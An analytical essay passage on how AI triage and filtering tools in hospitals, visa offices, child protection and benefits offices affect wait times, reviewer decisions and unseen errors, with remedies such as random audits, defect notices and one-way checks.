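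An urgent case that the software misses waits five minutes longer than it would have without triage if the software flags 10% of cases, and 44 minutes longer if it flags half. This makes it risky to lower the threshold to miss fewer urgent cases. For example, if 5% of cases are urgent, one setting might flag 10% of all cases and catch 90% of the urgent ones, while a more cautious setting flags half of all cases and catches 98%. Under the cautious setting, the average urgent case waits slightly longer (11.6 minutes instead of 11.3), and the few urgent cases it misses wait 98 minutes instead of 59.

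Triage also matters much less when an office receives few cases. If five cases arrive an hour, the average wait is six minutes without flags, and a flag saves about three minutes.

### Faster reports and better health

Radiologists usually read scans from a worklist, and hospitals can buy software that looks at each new scan and moves suspicious ones to the front. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these devices, most of which look for a single condition.

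This creates a problem even if the software makes no mistakes. Suppose a hospital has a device that detects blocked arteries in the brain but none that detects bleeding around it. Both conditions are urgent, but a patient with a bleed now waits behind everyone whose scan the device has flagged. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, simulated brain-imaging queues of this kind and found that the devices can substantially delay the diagnosis of urgent conditions they don't target. (They modelled a single radiologist, which makes both the savings and the delays as large as possible.)

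Buying a second device doesn't fully solve this, because the hospital then has to decide whether to treat all flagged scans alike or rank the conditions. In the simulations, ranking generally saved more time for patients with the top condition but caused longer delays for patients with other urgent conditions. The software's error rate wouldn't include these delays. They depend on which conditions the hospital bought software for and how it ranked them, and a manager may have made both choices.

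Studies of real hospitals show that the time savings vary a lot. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined a device for detecting blood clots in the lungs at a large academic hospital. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell only from 45 minutes to 42, which could easily be chance. A queueing model predicted both results fairly well. In the model, the difference arises mainly because scans arrive faster during working hours, so flagged scans have a longer queue to skip.

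This was a before-and-after comparison that overlapped with the pandemic, so other changes may have contributed. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the scans because the recorded times showed the report finished before the scan. The device probably delayed other patients very little, because the same radiologists read many other kinds of scan and it probably flagged fewer than one in 100 of the scans in their queue.

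The largest time saving that Thompson and colleagues cite from earlier research was for clots found on scans ordered for other reasons. At one hospital, the median time to a report on these fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, though another hospital found no significant change. A flag could greatly help a patient with an unsuspected clot if her scan would otherwise wait in a routine queue until the following week.

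But a faster report doesn't necessarily make anyone healthier. The best evidence on this is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software notified staff of suspicious X-rays so that they could report on them immediately. On the other days, staff could still see the software's findings when they opened an X-ray, but the findings didn't affect the order of reporting.

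| Median time from X-ray to | Without AI prioritisation | With AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either, and the trial didn't measure survival. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, but the result was the same for scans done within two weeks, with a median of eight days in both groups.

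The likely explanation is that reporting wasn't the main cause of delay. Thirteen hours is only about 1% of 46 days, and a patient with an early report still has to wait for a CT scanner and a clinic appointment. An earlier trial by Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, involved no AI but changed more of the process. Specially trained radiographers reported on X-rays immediately, and patients with suspicious results could have a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though only 49 patients had cancer.

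LungIMPACT is therefore good evidence for the defence, at least where the later stages are congested. But it included only 558 cancers, and its results are compatible with prioritisation making diagnosis from 17% faster to 16% slower, so a moderate effect is still possible. The same flag might also matter more in a hospital with spare CT appointments.

The radiologist's or radiographer's report seems to have mattered much more than the flag. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the person who read the X-ray found something abnormal, and 106 days in the 53 cases where the software found something but the person recorded nothing. Some of these cancers were presumably hard or impossible to see, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the person had definitely made an error. But if any of the 53 could have been caught, moving the X-rays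 up the list would not have been enough, and staff would also have had to take the software's findings more seriously.

### Traffic lights for visa applicants

A patient whose scan is flagged gets closer attention, which she probably wants, but visa applicants usually want less attention because more of it means more questions and a longer wait.

From at least 2015, the British Home Office used software called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green before an official assessed them. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) states that people with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and that officials examined their applications more intensively and sceptically and took longer to decide. This is one side's account, because Monckton's barristers acted for the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants,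 a charity that was challenging the tool in court. But Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having, and refused to publish, a list of countries it was more likely to consider a risk.

The charity argued that the tool was irrational and breached the Equality Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court considered the case. Its lawyers wrote that redesigning the process "does not mean that the [home secretary] accepts the allegations", according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. So no judge ruled on whether the tool discriminated or whether its ratings changed officials' decisions. During the redesign, the department planned to sort nearly all applications by personal attributes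 such as previous travel, but not nationality, India Inc. Group reported.

Campaigners also complained of "racist feedback loops". Such a loop could arise even if every official were fair. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries have a serious problem with their application. The tool rates the first country red, so officials spend an hour on each file and find all of the problems. It rates the second green, so they spend ten minutes on each file and find half. The refusal rates are then 10% and 5%. If the department uses those rates to set next year's ratings, the first country will stay red, and the statistics will seem to justify it.

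Canada's visitor visa system has a better design. Like IRCC's tool for visitor records, it can approve an applicant's eligibility but leaves everything else to officers. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how it sorts applications. Rules written by experienced visa officers first send complex applications, such as those that suggest a criminal record, to an officer. A model trained on past applications then sorts the rest into three tiers. Only Tier 1 applications get automatic approval of eligibility. These are the simplest cases, such as people who have visited Canada before without any problems.

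IRCC began using this system for applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to all other countries in 2022. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system makes the eligibility assessment 87% faster for simple files. The whole visa process doesn't speed up by as much, because the other checks still take time.

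Automatic approval can help the other applicants too, because it removes work instead of only reordering it. If software completely settled 10% of the cases in the earlier queue, arrivals would fall from 9 to 8.1 an hour, and everyone else's average wait would fall from 54 minutes to about 26. Canada's gain must be smaller, since officers still have to deal with part of every file. But approving a returning visitor quickly doesn't have to delay a first-time applicant, as it would if IRCC only moved the visitor's file to the front.

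To check the system's approvals, IRCC sent 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers every day without telling them that the model had already approved the applicants' eligibility. Up to February 2020, the officers agreed with the model 99% of the time. This is a good test for mistaken approvals, but it doesn't measure how many people in Tiers 2 and 3 belonged in Tier 1. The system might disadvantage those people, because they wait longer and an officer who knows their tier may be more inclined to doubt them.

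IRCC says its triage tools help assign files to suitable officers "without influencing their decisions". *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, by the Canadian immigration law firm Meurrens Law, suggests that officers might be "implicitly swayed" if they know an application's tier. No published study seems to have tested which is right. The firm has published approval rates by tier for the period up to January 2020, but these can't show whether the tier influences officers. A lower rate in Tier 3 could mean that the model correctly identified weak applications or that the label made officers stricter.

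Overall refusal rates are even weaker evidence about the label. Singh reported in Business Standard that Canada refused 1.95 million visitor visa applications in 2024, or 54%. Officers made all of those refusals, since the system can't refuse anyone. Triage might have contributed to the sharp rise that year, but a tougher immigration policy could explain it just as well.

Refused applicants have had limited success in challenging the technology itself. In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), a case about a refused study permit, Justice Aylen of the Federal Court held that using algorithms or AI to process applications isn't in itself procedurally unfair. Other cases have concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows officers many applications at once and, according to IRCC, contains no AI. Mondaq's *Aye Aye to AI* describes one in which the court found that the officer, not Chinook, had made the decision.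 The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that in another, *Mehrara*, the court set aside a refusal because the officer's reasons were inadequate.

These rulings focus on the officer's decision and reasons, as premise 4 of the defence would lead us to do. That approach works well against a careless refusal but helps little if a label made the officer more suspicious, because the written reasons will mention the applicant's weak finances and not her tier. The applicant may not even know that software sorted her file, as New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* points out. In a 2021 pilot for spouses' applications, the triage model wrote reports for officers to use in deciding eligibility, and IRCC deleted the reports afterwards.

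Some triage tools also get less scrutiny than others. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that the triage tools with completed impact assessments belong to a system that also approves applications. It lists assessments as "not required" for several tools that only sort, including the one for study permits. This makes sense if sorting never affects decisions, but that assumption needs to be tested.

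IRCC could test whether the tier affects officers' decisions by hiding it in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when officers can see it. Researchers have run a similar experiment with risk scores in child protection.

### Risk scores for calls about children

When someone calls a US child protection hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, staff must quickly decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). A family they screen out often never learns that anyone called. This decision is closer to a filter than to a queue, but its errors are unusual because parents don't benefit when a report passes the filter. Wrongly screening out a report may leave a child in danger, while a family that has done nothing wrong is investigated if staff wrongly screen it in.

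Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gives its call screeners a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the predicted chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. County policy treats the highest-risk cases as ones to investigate, but staff can depart from the recommendation. (They were also less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong.)

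Critics worried that a model trained on past decisions would reproduce the racial bias in those decisions. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the tool on its own would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers who used it. That supports the worry about the model, but the tool never decided on its own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff screened in slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children after they got the tool than before. Other things may have changed over the same period, and screening rates alone don't show whether staff were investigating the right families.

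*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tracked what happened to the children, in a large Colorado county that was adopting a similar tool from the same developers. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could see the tool's score for about half of the households, chosen at random. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

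The tool based its score mainly on the family's history with child protection services and didn't use the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate. A child with a long history could also get a high score when the new report didn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. The managers used examples like these to train workers not to rely on the score alone.

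The scores were moderately accurate. Given one child who was later placed in foster care and one who wasn't, the tool would score the first child higher about 76% of the time. But the scale was easy to misread. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of placement and a score of 20 meant 48%, so the risk more than tripled over five points. The workers knew that the risk didn't rise evenly, but they seem to have discussed only the score, not the percentage.

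Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also improved a broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect by 0.05 standard deviations, which looks small because most children in the sample never came to serious harm. The number of children in the most severely affected 1% fell by about 60%, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

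Workers screened in about 30% of reports with or without the score, so its net influence on the number of investigations was roughly zero. It still had gross influence, because it changed which children workers investigated. They didn't just investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new in the report. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to things it didn't cover, such as changes in the family's circumstances.

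The results on race are encouraging but weaker. Without the score, workers investigated Black children much more often than other children, even at similar levels of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and there was no clear increase in harm. But fewer than 4% of the children, about 170, were Black. Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups also roughly halved, though these changes weren't statistically significant.

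The main health result isn't overwhelming either. A difference that large in the broad index would appear by chance about 5% of the time, and the researchers chose how to combine the index's six components after registering the trial. Hospital visits are also only a proxy for abuse. However, the hospital records were independent of the workers' judgements, which is a big advantage over counting how often workers agreed with the score.

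A second trial found a different pattern. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a risk score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. The score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, possibly in part because some of the children no longer lived with their parents. They found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

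Both trials contradict the claim that an AI has little influence if it only informs the people who decide. In Northampton, a number shown on a screen affected which children left home. The influence seems to have been mostly good in both counties, so reducing it would have done harm. Without the score, workers in Colorado would have been just as free to choose whom to visit, but more children would probably have ended up in hospital.

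## Human review and other ways to reduce a filter's influence

The Colorado teams discussed new reports regardless of their score, so people made the decisions. Premise 4 of the defence, that a person decides the merits, is much weaker when software stops some cases before they reach a reviewer, because she can correct only the mistakes she sees.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the filter stopped 135 applications and passed 865. A perfect reviewer who read the 135 could restore all 45 false rejections, with less than a sixth of the reading needed to review the 865. Yet promises of human review, such as CRANE's, often cover only the cases that pass. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence.

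### Errors that nobody observes

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends to her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects the cases whose outcomes become known. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him.

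The problem makes a filter's mistakes hard to correct through retraining. Suppose a benefits office trains a checker on past claims, and the checker wrongly learns to stop every claim that contains a handwritten payslip. When the office retrains it a year later on the claims that staff decided, none of them includes a handwritten payslip, so nothing in the data contradicts the mistake. Adding the stopped claims as examples of bad ones, as la Caixa planned to do with removed proposals, would reinforce it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the right solution. Many filters will do better than this worst case, but an office can't tell from the accepted cases whether its own filter does.

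Fairness statistics can mislead for the same reason, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. An office might find that 98% of the claims it paid were valid in each of two groups, even though its filter wrongly stopped 2% of qualified claimants in one group and 10% in the other.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how little people can learn about a filter's recall from the cases it passes. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Nobody reads the other 800, so recall, the share of acceptable papers that were nominated, could be anywhere from 13% (120 of 920), if all 800 are acceptable, to 100%, if none are. Rereading the 200 papers more carefully wouldn't narrow this range.

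Agreement among the AI reviewers doesn't help either, since models with the same blind spot will agree on the same wrong answers. But a record of which reviewer found which paper can help. In the example, two reviewers each found 30 acceptable papers that nobody else found, and only six that they both found and the third reviewer missed. So little overlap suggests that all three missed many more. If being found by one of the two doesn't make a paper less likely to be found by the other, the three must have missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers, and recall is at most 44%. This method can reveal a bad filter, but it can't show that a filter is good, because there may be acceptable papers that every model misses.

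### Reviewers who see the AI's rejections

Reading the stopped cases helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should reach the next stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing 20 and rejecting 28. The screeners made some decisions without any AI output, some with only GPT-4's recommendation, and the rest with both its recommendation and written reasons.

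| Share of entries screeners passed | No AI | Recommendation only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejection on objective grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Overall, screeners who saw AI output were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The written reasons made little difference when the grounds for rejection were factual, but made screeners noticeably more likely to accept a rejection based on judgement. Experts were about as easily swayed as everyone else.

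Lane and colleagues suggest letting language models filter out entries that fail objective criteria before people see them. Their own figures give some reason for caution, because screeners working without AI passed 41% of the entries that GPT-4 would have rejected on supposedly objective grounds. Some of those screeners were probably too lenient, but premise 2 of the defence implies much less disagreement about facts than this.

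More agreement with the AI is an improvement if the AI is right. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a newer version of the study compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations without reasons improved the decisions. Adding reasons removed the benefit, because screeners accepted wrong rejections more often. GPT-4 is several generations old. A current model would presumably make fewer wrong rejections, but it would probably also write more convincing reasons for them.

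Explanations may work better when they reveal what a model relied on. In an experiment from *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with help from an AI that predicted defaults. They overrode it more often when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

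In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found even stronger deference. They asked 528 people online to choose three of five job candidates for interview, with four minutes to read all the résumés. Two White candidates and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Without AI, participants showed no significant preference by race. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured White candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, they favoured that group about as often. In some conditions, even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted their choices substantially towards it.

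This experiment probably exaggerates how readily people accept a bad rejection. The four main candidates were designed to be equally good, so participants could use the AI as a tiebreaker without choosing a worse candidate. Participants also weren't professional recruiters with a job to fill. But borderline candidates in a real office can look just as evenly matched, and a biased tiebreaker can exclude many people from one group without any single decision looking wrong.

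AI advice can also make reviewers less aware of their own uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people difficult questions across five experiments and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but few did once they had access to the AI. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying participants for accuracy helped only partly. This could undermine a rule like la Caixa's, under which a reviewer rescues a proposal if she has a reasonable doubt, because the software's verdict may remove the doubt.

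### Information, time and the cost of disagreeing

Call screeners in Allegheny County did much better. Between August 2016 and late 2017, a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score, which let *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compare the score staff saw with the correct one. Among families shown a middling score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, against about 30% of the rest. A strict filter would have stopped the cases with scores that were too low. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

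Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk families for mandatory investigation, and staff investigated 66% of them. They investigated 57% of the families that the fault had caused the tool to mark by mistake.

The screeners probably did well because they had information independent of the score. They had heard the call, which the score didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves, including data that the faulty software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A clerk who sees only an AI's summary of a file and the word "incomplete" has much less basis for disagreeing. Staff who have never worked without the software may also find it harder to challenge.

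Reviewers need time to use that information. At Cigna, an American health insurer, software called PxDx flagged claims when the treatment wasn't on a list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, published by Becker's, reports more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for speeding up payments and that the press had grossly mischaracterised it.

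Customers sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Under Cigna's health plan, a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary. The judge rejected the company's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

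Disagreeing with the software can also take more work than agreeing. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on. The charity Privacy International found from official documents that staff must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for how often they accept. Neither source gives the acceptance rate, which would show whether the extra work matters. A little extra work doesn't always prevent disagreement. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory investigation, and they still did so about a third of the time.

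A more accurate filter can make human review harder. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave some of 181 professional recruiters a good AI and others a worse one. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately. If a filter is wrong once in 500 files, a clerk checking its decisions can go for weeks without finding a mistake, and keeping her attentive becomes expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches a similar conclusion about the cost of motivating reviewers.

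*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies: having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, lightening their workloads, and auditing a sample of their agreements. Recording an independent judgement is probably the most useful, but it takes a lot of time because the reviewer does all the work that the filter was supposed to save. An office could require it for one rejection in 20 and use the results to measure how often its staff change their minds after seeing the AI's answer.

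### One-way checks

An office can avoid most of these problems by using a one-way check, which passes cases by itself but never rejects any. Canada's visa system and Nebraska's Medicaid software work this way. If the software doesn't recognise a payslip, the claim goes to a caseworker instead of being closed.

This takes staff time. If the software can safely pass 700 of 1,000 applications, people still have to read the other 300. False passes also become more serious, since staff may never review those cases. Checking a blind sample of automatic approvals, as Canada did, is a sensible way to catch these errors.

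A one-way check still makes the applicants it doesn't pass wait longer, and it may change how officials see them. If 100 of the original 1,000 applications had a real defect and the software passed only sound ones, the defective share of the caseworker's pile rises from a tenth to a third. She may reasonably become more suspicious, although two-thirds of the applications in her pile are sound. She will also find small irregularities that nobody looks for in the cases that passed automatically. As in Nebraska, this extra scrutiny will fall mostly on people who are badly described in official records. Adding some unlabelled, automatically passed cases to her pile would make it harder for her to treat a file's arrival as a bad sign.

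### Defect notices and cure periods

When an office wants software to stop incomplete files, it can send the applicant a notice that names the defect and give her time to fix it. She should keep her original filing date, or the corrected file could still count as late. The San Francisco evidence suggests that extra days matter a great deal, and Strasbourg's stricter rule shows what happens when applicants must fix defects by the filing deadline.

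Suppose the earlier filter sent a notice to each of the 45 applicants it wrongly stopped. If 90% of the notices arrived and 80% of the recipients resolved the problem, about 32 applicants would get through and 13 would still be stopped. The office would have to process those 32 files twice, and some people might start sending half-finished forms to reserve a date. Limiting each application to one notice would probably discourage this.

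A notice works best when something really is missing. An applicant whose payslip is already in the file may upload the same scan again and get the same notice. The notice therefore needs an option such as "I have already sent this", which sends the file to a person. A cure period also does little for an applicant whom the software has judged out of scope or unpromising, because she can't fix that by adding a document.

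### Thresholds that protect good cases

A funder can also choose the threshold by deciding how many good cases it is willing to lose. One method of doing this, conformal prediction, works even if the software is poor.

Suppose the funder wants 95% of fundable proposals to pass the filter. It takes 199 past proposals that reviewers considered fundable, has the software score them, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next fundable proposal comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions among the 199 scores. Only the lowest ten positions are below the threshold, so the chance of rejecting the proposal is 10 in 200, or 5%.

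With a bad model, this guarantee requires a threshold so low that nearly everything passes. Using the best model from the British study of grant proposals, and the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a funder that wants to keep 95% of the top tenth could reject only about 13% of proposals. If reading the other 87% is still too much work, the funder needs a better model or another method.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the 199 examples. They have to include the kinds of proposals that the filter would stop, and a funder that has already used the filter for years may have no record of how good those were. If applicants start using chatbots to improve their writing, last year's scores may no longer apply. The 5% is also an average, so a funder could lose 2% of good proposals in established fields and 20% in unusual ones. To protect the unusual ones, it would need a separate threshold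 with its own examples.

### Random audits

The most direct way to find false rejections is to send a random share of the stopped cases to reviewers anyway, without telling them which cases the filter had stopped. An office that stops 15,000 cases a year could send one in 50, or 300 cases.

If people re-examine 300 randomly chosen rejections and find that none was wrong, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. If 1% of rejections were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. When reviewers find no errors, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. If they find one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

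| Error rate the office wants to rule out | Rejections to examine, if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The office needs a separate sample for each group whose error rate it wants to check. If disabled applicants account for 5% of rejections, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 rejections were correct, the error rate for disabled applicants could be as high as 18%. The office would have to examine about 300 rejections of disabled applicants to reach the same 1% limit. Doing this for five groups would take about 1,500 reviews.

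A low error rate among rejections can still mean many errors. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice stopped more than 250,000 cases in two years, so a 1% error rate would mean more than 2,500 mistakes. A filter with a low error rate among rejections can also have poor recall, which is the share of qualified people it passes. If a filter stops 10,000 people and 1% of them were qualified, it has lost 100 qualified people. That loss matters much more if the filter passed only 400 other qualified people, for a recall of 80%, than if it passed 9,900, for a recall of 99%.

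The audit also depends on how well its reviewers catch errors. If they miss half of the false rejections they see, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out only an error rate above 2%, so reviewers shouldn't know that the software rejected the file. When judging merit, they may never learn the right answer, since research that nobody funds produces no results. Medicine has a similar problem when treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to the other patients, which are imperfect but better than leaving those patients out.

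In Chang and Zhang's example, experts auditing the 800 unread papers would have to read 192 of them to estimate the number of missed acceptable papers to within 50. The venue could instead add a fourth AI reviewer. If it resembled the other three, it would find at most 30 more acceptable papers, whereas the audit should find at least 36 on average, under the earlier assumption about overlap. Adding the AI would take much less expert time, because experts would read only its new nominations. But only the audit would let the venue estimate how many acceptable papers are still missing.

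Passing some cases at random can also stop a filter from repeating its mistakes, provided they include cases well below the threshold. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about software that decides which actions another AI system carries out. Randomizing only among candidates that already qualify leaves the scores of those below the cutoff uncorrected, so every candidate needs some minimum chance of getting through. In the benefits example, a few claims with handwritten payslips would then reach caseworkers each month, and the next version of the checker could learn that many of them were valid.

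### Reasons and appeals

An appeal involves the claimant, who knows the file best. She can see at once that the software missed the second page of her payslip, while a reviewer might take several minutes to notice. But she needs to know what the software found, so a notice that says only "ineligible" loses most of this advantage. Giving reasons to the claimant also carries less risk than giving them to a reviewer, because the claimant has every motive to look for mistakes in them.

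Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of appealed Cigna denials were overturned. We can't infer from this how many of the other denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, 12,000 denials would be overturned and 285,000 would remain unexamined. ProPublica's reporting suggested that Cigna could save millions of dollars a year when patients didn't appeal, which gives a company little reason to make appealing easy.

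Appeals could be more useful against software than against clerks, because software repeats its mistakes. An office that loses an appeal over one kind of payslip could search its rejected files for the same kind and reopen all those cases, including those of people who had given up. This would take far less work than finding the same errors by random audit.

### Different models and lotteries

An office could also stop a case only when two different models reject it. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject only 0.25%. But the actual benefit is smaller, because models share many of their errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4%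 for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A person may therefore provide a better second opinion than another model.

Different models may also share a bias against people who write without AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had written, even when the content was equally good. If employers used different models, applicants who wrote with one company's chatbot would lose their advantage at some employers, but applicants who wrote their own résumés could still be at a disadvantage at all of them.

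A lottery treats borderline applicants more evenly. Suppose five funders use the same model, and a biologist's proposal scores just below the threshold at all of them. Without a lottery, all five screen it out. If each funder passes a random half of its borderline proposals, the chance that all five screen it out is about 3%. The lottery also produces evidence, because reviewers see some proposals that the threshold would have stopped.

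The software still has a lot of influence over who enters the lottery, and someone has to decide how wide the borderline band should be. A wide band gives reviewers more weak proposals to read, while a narrow one leaves most false rejections uncorrected. Applicants may also resent losing by chance, although a 0.01 difference in a model's score may be hardly more meaningful than a random draw.

Lotteries suit fixed budgets much better than entitlements. A funder with a fixed budget has to turn away some good proposals, but a benefits office owes the money to every claimant who meets the conditions and can't refuse her because she lost a lottery. The office could use a lottery only to decide which borderline claims to reread first.
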